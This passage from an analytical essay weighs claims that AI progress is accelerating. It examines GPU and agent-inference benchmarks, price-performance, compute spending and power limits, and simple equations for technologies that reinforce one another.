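The proponents' main answer is that AI could supply the missing researchers. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI could soon become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was reacting to news from the week before, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, after working with the company's AI model Claude. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers to expect rapid change. He writes in *Import AI 477* (2026), which reprints the speech, that AI is beginning to work at the frontier of science, "sometimes autonomously".

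If AI systems can replace researchers, the equation of Bloom and colleagues supports the proponents' case, because it makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. Suppose AI made the chip industry's research workforce ten times larger overnight. Progress would at first be ten times faster, then slow as ideas got harder to find. If they got harder to find at the historical rate, chips would go through about 17 more doublings before progress fell back to its old pace. For the acceleration to last, the workforce would have to keep growing.

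How much AI adds may depend on the kind of work it does. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research and works in it, predicts that within a few years AI will be better than any human at some of the engineering behind AI systems, which would make experiments far easier to run. But Lambert doesn't expect this to make the models themselves dramatically different, and thinks good ideas will become more valuable as the engineering becomes easy. If so, AI will add much more to the engineering side of research than to invention. AI's recent work in mathematics suggests that it can contribute to invention too, but research in mathematics doesn't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to recover, as research in biology and medicine often does.

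### Invention is faster than use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this kind of waiting will set the pace. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) became the most widely discussed alternative to forecasts of sudden change. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

They divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which whole industries take it up and reorganise around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the others. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan warns of a big gap between models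 and products, and says that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

Some limits come from the need to run experiments. An AI system might propose a new drug within minutes, but doctors still have to give it to patients and see what happens. Companies learn how a product fails by watching people use it, and they can't safely give an untested product to millions of people just to learn faster.

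Safety concerns slow the use of AI most where mistakes can cause serious harm. Prospect describes two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Hospitals have tried AI tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the tools have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because drivers meet so many unusual situations on the road. A car that handles 99 percent of them may impress in a demonstration, but it isn't safe enough to drive alone.

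Organisations take even longer to change. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The big improvements came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This required new buildings, skills and ways of managing people, and it took about 40 years.

The argument doesn't depend on AI models failing to improve, so their rapid progress since September 2025 doesn't refute it. That month, many readers turned to the essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that such readers might not have understood the thesis.

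Narayanan restated the position in July 2026, in a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the continuity with the past. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. The qualification matters because many people who expect acceleration expect exactly this. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but argues that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, since the later stages would still take time. A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026).

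They also worry that AI could make some bottlenecks worse. *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) points out that scientists publish far more papers than they used to without making correspondingly more progress. If researchers lack the time to absorb existing results, tools that produce more papers won't help much.

Critics have attacked the essay from two directions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. On this view, AI may be so unlike earlier technologies that governing it and making it safe are urgent. A discussion on the forum LessWrong notes its similarities to blogger Scott Alexander's earlier reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that people were adopting AI unusually fast and that professionals had started using chatbots for serious work without waiting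 for their institutions to approve. From the other side, the education writer Audrey Watters's *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) objects to treating AI as normal at all.

People who expect acceleration can reply that AI needs less new infrastructure than electricity did, because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own. They can add, more importantly, that AI research faces few of the obstacles that slow hospitals. A laboratory can test a new model on its own machines, and the developers who invent a tool can start using it the same day. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor compare with their own view, depends on this second point, because in it AI systems take over AI research within a company long before most of the economy has changed.

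This reply is stronger for AI than for the wider claim. It explains how AI could improve very quickly out of public view while the rest of the world moved slowly, but it doesn't explain how drug trials, which are part of biotechnology, would get faster.

### Does every exponential turn into an S-curve?

No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever, so every exponential trend must eventually flatten. The simplest S-curve, called a logistic curve, shows why people find it so hard to tell when. Its growth rate is

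growth rate = r × (1 − y / K)

where r is the rate at the start, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. When a technology has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, it is still growing at 99 percent of its original rate, and no one could detect the difference in ordinary data. But if it began by doubling every year, it is then less than seven years from the halfway point, where its growth rate will have fallen by half.

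A ceiling can therefore be close without showing in the data, but the argument doesn't establish how close it is. A ceiling a century away wouldn't affect the next ten years.

Older computing trends provide some evidence. Volkan Gurses reviews five of them in *How far can we push computing?* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2026). The table follows a summary of that article by the news site Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026).

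| Trend | What improved | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Transistors on a chip | Slowed |
| Dennard scaling | Power use of smaller transistors | Ended |
| Koomey's law | Calculations per unit of energy | Beginning to slow |
| Kryder's law | Data on a given area of magnetic disk | Slowed to a crawl |
| Keck's law | Capacity of optical fibre | Flattening |

Koomey's *What's next for computing?* (2026) examines Moore's law using a database of processors up to 2025 and concludes that the growth in transistors on ordinary computer processors is "definitely slowing".

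Koomey's law is named after Jonathan Koomey, who found with several colleagues in 2011 that the energy efficiency of computing had doubled every 1.6 years since the first computers. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* later reported that efficiency at full power had been improving more slowly since about 2000. A common estimate for the slower pace is a doubling every 2.6 years, which lowers the gain over a decade from about 76 times to about 14. Efficiency in idle and standby modes improved faster for a while, which may matter more for laptops because they rarely run at full power. AI data centres run much closer to full power, so these gains don't help them much.

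Growth in disk storage density, known as Kryder's law, has slowed a great deal, but a long average hides the slowdown. IBM's first disk drive, from the 1950s, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch, and modern drives store well over a trillion. Science and Culture's *How Small Became Beautiful* (2026) counts this as about 30 doublings in 70 years, or one every 2.3 years.

Gurses sees the boom in data centres as the clearest sign of the stall, since companies are buying more hardware to get the gains that used to come from smaller components. But he points out that the five trends are observations about engineering, and that the limits set by physics are much further away. The closest of these limits is on energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, and today's chips use less than a million times that minimum.

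Huang hopes to cut the energy for each calculation by a factor of two or three every year. If all of that came from more efficient circuits, chips would use up the remaining factor of a million and reach Landauer's minimum in less than 20 years at the lower rate and less than 13 at the higher one. Engineers could postpone this by writing software that needs fewer calculations, or perhaps by building reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information. Either way, hyper Moore's law has to be temporary, even if it lasts for the ten years Huang has in mind.

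Kurzweil answers all such arguments by saying that new technologies take over from exhausted ones. Henry Kressel, writing for the OECD, broadly agrees about electronics. He says established lines of innovation reach diminishing returns, but unexpected innovations can then raise the rate of progress again. In storage, for example, flash memory, which is made of transistors, took over many of the jobs of magnetic disks.

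It can be difficult to tell whether a technology is being exhausted or replaced. *The pace of progress 4 years later* finds that the chip industry's official roadmap has delayed several of its targets for smaller components. One reason for this apparent slowdown is that manufacturers have become better at combining chips in one package, which makes further shrinking less urgent.

Koomey thinks large gains remain in software and in the design of whole systems, and cites a 2020 article in *Science* by Charles Leiserson and colleagues. They rewrote a program for multiplying two large grids of numbers so that it made full use of the processor, and it ran more than 60,000 times faster. Few programs have that much waste, and a programmer can remove it only once. Many successors to Moore's law have this weakness. Moore's law produced the same gain every two years for decades, whereas the gains from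 better software or lower precision vary in size and come at unpredictable times. Kurzweil's history gives good reason to expect more such gains, but it doesn't show that they will arrive fast enough to keep the growth rate constant, let alone raise it.

### Where the sides really disagree

Much of the argument comes from measuring different things. Huang talks about the performance of AI systems, Bloom and colleagues about percentage growth per researcher, and Narayanan and Kapoor about effects on the economy. They could all be right, since AI computing could triple every year while chip companies needed ever more engineers and most hospitals worked much as they do now. They would really disagree only if they made conflicting claims about the same measure, such as the computing a dollar buys, the number of effective new drugs or the output of an average worker.

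Even if both sides agree on a measure, they can disagree about whether its growth rate is rising. Constant exponential growth would be enough to refute a claim of acceleration, so critics don't have to show that progress is slowing. Proponents have to show that the yearly growth factor keeps increasing and that rising budgets don't explain the increase. If AI is supplying the missing researchers, progress per dollar of research should start to improve in fields where it has been falling for decades.

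The wider claim also requires biotechnology and quantum computing to speed up AI in return, but critics doubt that they do. If the critics are right, AI helps the other two fields but improves no faster because of them. The only remaining feedback loop would be AI's effect on AI research, which is the one development that Narayanan says could overturn his view.

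## Does AI computing double or triple every year?

Both sides accept that AI computing has grown fast, but its yearly growth depends on what one measures. Single chips have improved more slowly than Huang hopes. The machines that run AI models for many users at once have recently improved faster than he hopes. Total computing capacity has also more than doubled every year, partly because companies keep spending more on it.

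### Single chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of the 102 GPUs that Nvidia had released for data centres from the mid-2000s to 2025. They then fitted an exponential curve to each specification:

Y = α e^(βt)

Here Y is the specification (such as calculations per second), t is the year, and α and β are constants. The yearly growth factor is e^β and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

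At 16-bit precision, performance grew by a factor of 1.62 a year, doubling every 1.43 years. At 32-bit precision, it grew by a factor of 1.51 a year, doubling every 1.67 years. Both rates are faster than Moore's law but well short of doubling every year. At the 16-bit rate, chips become about 125 times faster in ten years, while doubling every year, the lower end of Huang's range, would make them 1,024 times faster. Counting only the fastest GPU of each year raises the 16-bit factor to 1.69.

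Memory has improved much more slowly. The amount of memory on each GPU doubled every 3.29 years, and its bandwidth, the speed at which the GPU can read it, doubled every 3.41 years. A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. A language model's hardware has to reread a large part of the model to produce each token, so faster circuits often spend more time waiting for data.

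Two earlier Epoch AI studies found growth of only 1.36 times a year at 16 bits. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, those studies covered 170 devices from several makers, including some little-used ones. Epoch AI also analysed tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two because more of one leaves less room on the chip for the other. Their figure is probably the better guide to what AI companies bought, but both figures are well below 2.

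Huang's law gives a much higher rate. In the version Huang presented in 2024, Nvidia's P100 chip from 2016 performs 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and its B200 from 2024 performs 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity. This is a gain of about 1,000 times in eight years, or 2.4 times each year. But halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for another factor of two. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130 times, or 1.84 times each year. Even that is higher than the long-run average, probably because the comparison starts just before Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017.

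AI developers do use 4-bit numbers, so the full gain is real for them, even if Nvidia can't repeat it.

Nvidia has also improved its chips for AI partly by making them worse for scientific computing. Their 64-bit performance, which scientists need for many simulations, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

All these figures are peak ratings from data sheets. They assume a clock speed that a chip can't sustain for long, so they are most useful for comparing one chip with another.

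### What a dollar buys

Nvidia's release prices have risen by 14.8 percent a year, although Huang wants cost to fall as fast as performance rises. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, which is the pace of Moore's law. They left out about a third of the GPUs because they could not find prices for them.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since the start of 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the amount spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score,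 which removes most of the distortion in Huang's law.

Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money was spent on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to the next generation, Blackwell. Depending on which period was measured, the data would suggest either that Huang was right or that progress had almost stopped.

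A longer comparison suggests that neither period was typical. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar. That again averages 1.49 times a year over the nine years, so the latest spurt has not raised the long-run rate.

Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much computing performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. Nvidia could improve its price-performance by charging less, without making better chips.

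Energy efficiency has grown slightly faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance per watt of each year's fastest GPU grew by a factor of 1.55 a year, which is also short of the doubling Huang hopes for.

### Whole systems running AI models

Huang was talking about performance at scale, and a data-sheet rating is a poor guide to how well dozens of chips work together. Benchmarks that run real AI models measure this better. The most demanding ones use agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. Each step builds on everything before it, so the machine keeps earlier intermediate results in a memory cache instead of recalculating them.

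AgentPerf, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions on a machine and measures how many it can handle at once without becoming too slow. Nvidia reports results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on its GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. In a test that required about 30 tokens per second, the rack supported 61,400 agents per megawatt, while H200 machines supported 2,600. That is about 24 times as many, although Nvidia claims "up to 20x" in its headline. Per GPU, the rack supported 41 times as many agents.

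SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark replays 393 anonymised sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that Nvidia's B300, in eight-GPU servers, had 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 on the model Qwen3.5. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which used an earlier SemiAnalysis benchmark of simpler, single requests, found that Blackwell systems produced between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper systems, depending on how fast each user received tokens.

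The yearly factor is the nth root of such a gain, where n is the number of years between the two chips. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and Epoch's data show heavy sales by early 2023. The first GB300 sales came in the second quarter of 2025. Over two and a half years, the 12-fold gain in AgentX equals 2.7 times a year, and the range in *InferenceX v2* equals 2.5 to 5.3 times a year.

AgentPerf's 24-fold gain is harder to convert to a yearly rate because its baseline is the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory. Over the two and a half years between the H100 and the GB300, the gain is 3.5 times a year. That may be slightly too low, since an H100 would probably have done worse than the H200. Counting from the H200, which reached customers only about a year before the GB300, would give 24 times a year, but most of a generation's progress would then be counted as a single year's.

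Epoch has a more cautious estimate, based on a model of the hardware instead of a test. Its Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the index rates one GB300 at eight times an H200. That is growth of 2.3 times a year over the same two and a half years.

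The gain per dollar is smaller. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's rated performance at 3.54 times the H200's, and Epoch puts the GB300's performance per dollar at 2.33 times the H100's. These figures imply that the newer chip costs about 1.5 times as much, so a dollar spent on chips buys roughly five times as much inference as before, or 1.9 times as much each year.

### Where the gains come from

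A chip with 3.5 times the rated performance can do 10 or 20 times as much useful work only if the older chip wasted much of its capacity. Blackwell systems have removed several causes of that waste.

In *InferenceX v2*, the GB300 at 4 bits produced up to 100 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100 at 8 bits. With both at 8 bits, the GB300 still produced up to 65 times as many. Lower precision therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.5.

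Memory matters more for agents because their caches are large. The B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200, the earlier Blackwell chip. Because the AI model takes up a fixed amount of memory, the room left for the cache roughly doubled in Quilici and colleagues' test, from 22 million tokens to 43 million. The data needed was already in the B300's fastest memory 91 percent of the time while it served 384 sessions, compared with 73 percent for the B200 while it served about half as many. In a different test, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* attributes a 2.31-fold gain in performance per dollar to the same increase in memory, even though the newer system cost 20 percent more per GPU to own and run.

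Linking more GPUs together reduces repeated work. Many large models consist of separate parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If 32 GPUs share one copy of a model with 670 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each GPU reads only about 21 billion of them. If the GPUs instead work in groups of eight, each group needs its own copy and each GPU reads four times as many parameters.

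Sharing one copy requires constant communication, which the rack speeds up. Its GPUs exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, while GPUs in separate servers typically manage 50 to 100. Hopper servers had fast links among only eight GPUs. At 60 tokens per second for each user, Patel and colleagues found that a GPU in a linked Blackwell rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a similar GPU in an eight-GPU server.

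Software keeps improving after the hardware ships. The Decoder reports that Nvidia got 2.7 times the performance from the same machines through software alone. Some fixes are simple. Programmers got 27 percent more output from one program by making it reuse its instructions for the chip instead of preparing new ones almost every time the length of a request changed.

These improvements multiply, as Dally's four did, but some of them can happen only once. Going from 8 linked GPUs to 72 brought a large gain. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72, so it can't repeat that step. Epoch's index reflects this, with the gain falling from eightfold between the H200 and the GB300 to about 2.2 times between the GB300 and the next generation.

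### What "up to" hides

A machine can serve many people slowly or a few people quickly, a choice Patel and colleagues compare to running a bus or a race car. The gain from new hardware depends on which the owner wants. The H100 could barely deliver 116 tokens per second to each user, so almost any newer machine would have looked far better at that speed. The newer hardware's advantage per dollar was 65 times at 116 tokens per second, but 9.7 times at 40. Both figures are valid, but only customers who need very fast answers get the larger gain.

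The advantage disappears under some conditions. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was still competitive with the B200 per dollar when it served only a few DeepSeek sessions at a time. On another model, MiniMax M3, ordinary eight-GPU servers performed better per dollar than the more expensive racks. At 130 tokens per second, the rack in Patel and colleagues' tests had almost no advantage over separate servers.

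Old hardware can also look worse than it is because nobody has written good software for it. Quilici and colleagues say Hopper chips struggle to run Kimi K3, a very large model, partly because programmers have concentrated on newer chips.

Faster output can mean a longer wait before it starts. One change to the scheduling software raised output on AgentX by 141 percent, but the typical wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

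Models of hardware can overestimate performance. When Epoch checked its index against Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput.

Still, not every large figure from Nvidia is just advertising. In 2024, Huang promised that Blackwell would run AI models up to 30 times faster than the H100. SemiAnalysis criticised the comparison at the time, but its own tests two years later found gains of up to 100 times. Both figures are best cases.

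The early figures for Rubin vary even more. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent tasks. Three months later, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain of more than 10 times on a different agent benchmark. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* notes that this result was preliminary and that MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, had not yet confirmed it. It also reports that Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300. For ordinary inference, Nvidia claims gains of up to 2.5 and 3.7 times on two models, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026).

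If Rubin systems reach customers in large numbers around the end of 2026, about a year and a half after the GB300, these figures imply an improvement of between 1.6 and almost 10 times a year. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), the only analysis from outside Nvidia that covers cost, used engineering samples. It found that Rubin delivered 5 times the performance per dollar of the GB200, which first sold in late 2024. This is an improvement of about 2.2 times a year.

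### How much computing the world is adding

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth is therefore within Huang's range, but slower than in 2023. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*).

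The capacity to run agents has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell chips' advantages in memory and communication. These chips provided half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026, but about 73 percent of its capacity for agents.

Epoch expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Because these additions are growing more slowly than total capacity, growth in the total must eventually slow too.

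The computing used for training has grown fastest over the long run. For the leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is about a 10,000-fold increase, and a single exponential fits the whole period.

### Better chips or bigger budgets?

A simple identity separates the two:

growth in computing = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

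New capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49, so spending must grow by a factor of about 1.7 (2.5 / 1.49). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 57 percent of the growth in new capacity and price-performance for 43 percent.

Epoch finds that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. Training compute grows by a factor of 5, which leaves 1.43 for everything that makes computing cheaper. Spending therefore accounts for 78 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The contribution from better technology is close to Moore's old rate of 1.41 a year.

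Growth in AI computing comes from both higher spending and better performance per dollar, and the balance between them changes from year to year. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to chip spending of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024 while performance per dollar rose only 23 percent, so spending accounted for most of that year's growth. In 2025, when Blackwell arrived, performance per dollar accounted for most of the growth, rising 91 percent while spending rose about 63 percent.

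The computing power of whole sites has also grown more through size than through efficiency. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5 times a year, while their power use and hardware cost both doubled each year. Performance per dollar and per watt therefore grew only 1.25 times a year. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold each year, so more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.33 a year.

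This supports the critics who say that companies have bought much of the growth.

### How long spending can keep growing

Spending does not yet appear to be levelling off. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a growth rate of roughly 1.6 times a year. Demand appears to be growing faster than supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The same source reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

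But this growth in spending would soon become hard to sustain. If spending on chips kept growing by a factor of 1.7 a year from $196 billion in 2025, it would reach about $2.8 trillion in 2030 and $23 trillion in 2034, the end of Huang's ten years. The whole US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, at perhaps 3 percent a year, new capacity can grow only by a factor of about 1.5 a year unless price-performance improves faster.

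Training faces a tighter limit because its cost grows 3.5-fold a year, about twice as fast as total spending on chips. The largest training runs therefore take up a growing share of the industry's budget. If the largest run cost 1 percent of that budget today, the largest run in a little over six years would take all of it. Growth in training therefore has to slow to the industry's pace well before Huang's decade is over.

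Power is the other constraint. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year and energy efficiency improves 1.33 to 1.55 times a year, utilities will have to supply AI with roughly 80 to 150 gigawatts by the start of 2030, or 16 to 30 times what New York City needs.

Companies can build quickly, though. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so projects already under way will determine much of the growth until 2028. The largest site today, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so the capacity of the largest site would keep growing by a factor of 2.2 a year until then.

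Epoch thinks current trends can continue through 2030. This seems plausible if investors stay confident, but it covers only about six of the ten years Huang had in mind.

### Which versions of the claim hold up

| Measure | Period | Yearly factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (transistors per chip) | since 1975 | 1.41 | Moore |
| Huang's hope (AI performance at scale) | 2024 to 2034 | 2 to 3 | Huang |
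| Memory size and bandwidth per GPU | mid-2000s to 2025 | 1.23 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 16-bit performance per GPU | mid-2000s to 2025 | 1.62 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 16-bit performance per watt, fastest GPUs | 2007 to 2025 | 1.55 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Price-performance of all AI chips sold | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 | Epoch AI |
| Modelled agent capacity per GPU | Hopper to GB300 | 2.3 | *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* |
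| Agent performance per dollar (AgentX) | H100 to B300 | 2.7 | Quilici and colleagues |
| Tokens per dollar (InferenceX) | Hopper to Blackwell | 2.5 to 5.3 | Patel and colleagues |
| Agents per megawatt (AgentPerf) | Hopper to GB300 | 3.5 | NVIDIA |
| New computing capacity sold | since 2024 | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| World capacity for running agents | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 | Epoch AI |
| Computing used to train leading models | since 2020 | 5 | Epoch AI |

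Huang is right about the recent performance of whole systems that run large AI models. In SemiAnalysis's tests, tokens per dollar more than doubled every year from Hopper to Blackwell, so these systems also met his demanding condition on cost. But the evidence covers only one change of generation, which included the one-time step from 8 linked GPUs to 72. In Epoch's more conservative model, the gain per dollar is just under a doubling every year.

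He is also right about the total amount of computing, if growth from buying more chips counts. The data do not support the claim for single chips or for rated performance per dollar, which have grown by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 a year.

None of these measures shows sustained acceleration. Growth in new capacity has slowed since 2023, training compute has grown at a steady rate, and price-performance since 2023 has risen no faster than the long-run rate measured from the P100.

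The next test is Rubin, which has to produce about 2.8 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB300 to keep up a doubling every year, or about 5.2 times as many to keep up a tripling. Independent testers would have to measure this on machines customers can buy, with the same model and the same speed for each user. They should also report results at a fixed precision.

Epoch's price-performance series will show whether another flat period followed the Blackwell spurt. Rubin's successor will be even more informative, because a third change of generation would make it much easier to tell a lasting trend from a single large jump.

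## When technologies that help one another grow faster than exponentially

Steady growth in AI computing doesn't rule out the wider claim. AI, biotechnology and quantum computing could each improve at a constant rate on their own and still accelerate together if each made the others improve faster. But such mutual improvement doesn't always cause acceleration. A few short equations show when it does, and records from many technologies give some idea of which equations are realistic.

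### One technology that improves itself

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, and suppose that engineers use the technology to improve it further. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = r × A^(1+k)

The left side is the speed of improvement. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate, r × A^k. If k is zero, the growth rate stays at r as the technology improves, and growth is exponential. If k is below zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. If k is above zero, the growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity after 1/(r × k) years if A starts at 1.

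Here are three cases that all start at the pace of Moore's law:

| k | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 20 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20 times | 194 times | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0 | 32 times | 1,024 times | Growth stays exponential |
| 0.1 | 70 times | about 135,000 times | Infinite in year 29 |

The history of chips suggests that k is normally negative. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of chip density took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before, so k would be about −0.19 with a fixed workforce. Chip progress would accelerate through its own feedback only if each doubling added more than 14 percent to the effective research workforce, perhaps by making AI researchers faster or cheaper.

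Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), gives an example in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A.

The equation also leaves out the delay before an improvement feeds back. Engineers have to design, build and install a better tool before anyone can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, if a technology's level starts at 2 and squares every year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. That is faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite in every year.

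Ord illustrates the role of generation time with a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. If AI systems did all the work of improving computers, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time until the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, speed would become infinite after four years. But if nobody could build a new generation of chips in less than three months, speed would settle into doubling every three months. That is a 16-fold increase each year, which is very fast but still exponential.

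Living cells take time to grow, which would limit the speed of any feedback loop that included biotechnology, however fast its AI became.

Super-exponential loops have existed, though. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the last million years. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which fed more people. The pattern broke down in the twentieth century, when richer families had fewer children. People kept having ideas, but those ideas no longer led to more people, and losing that one link was enough to stop the acceleration.

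### Two technologies that help each other

Now let x be a fast-growing field, such as AI computing, and y a slower one, such as biotechnology:

dx/dt = 0.9 × x + c × y

dy/dt = d × x + 0.3 × y

In this illustration, x on its own would multiply by about 2.46 each year, and y by about 1.35. The constant c measures how much y helps x, and d measures how much x helps y.

If help flows only from x to y, then c is zero and x keeps its rate of 0.9, while y, the slow field, speeds up. With d = 0.1 and both fields starting at 1, y multiplies by about 1.5 a year at first, 2.2 a year after five years and 2.4 a year after ten. This acceleration is real, and y's line on a logarithmic chart would bend upwards during that decade. But y's growth rate can't rise above 0.9, so the acceleration fades as y's rate approaches that of x.

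If y helps x equally in return (c = d = 0.1), both fields approach a shared rate of about 0.916, or 2.50 times a year. The fast field has gained almost nothing from the loop. The formula for the shared rate shows why:

shared rate = ½ × (a + b + √((a − b)² + 4cd))

Here a and b are the rates at which the two fields grow on their own. The help enters only through the product cd, so if either c or d is zero, the loop adds nothing to the faster rate. When both are small, the gain is roughly cd / (a − b), which in this example is 0.01 / 0.6, or 0.017.

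When two fields help each other more, both grow faster, but their growth rate does not keep rising. If c and d are both 0.5, the shared rate stays at 1.18, so both fields grow about 3.3-fold each year. The same is true of any number of fields, as long as each one's progress is a sum of fixed multiples of the current levels, so three fields can amplify one another forever and still grow at a single exponential rate.

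### When one field raises another's growth rate

The result changes if x acts on the growth rate of y:

dy/dt = (0.3 + d × x) × y

Every increase in x now makes y grow by a larger percentage each year. Since x keeps increasing, y grows super-exponentially, even if y does not affect the growth of x. If y also raised the growth rate of x, both would reach infinity in finite time.

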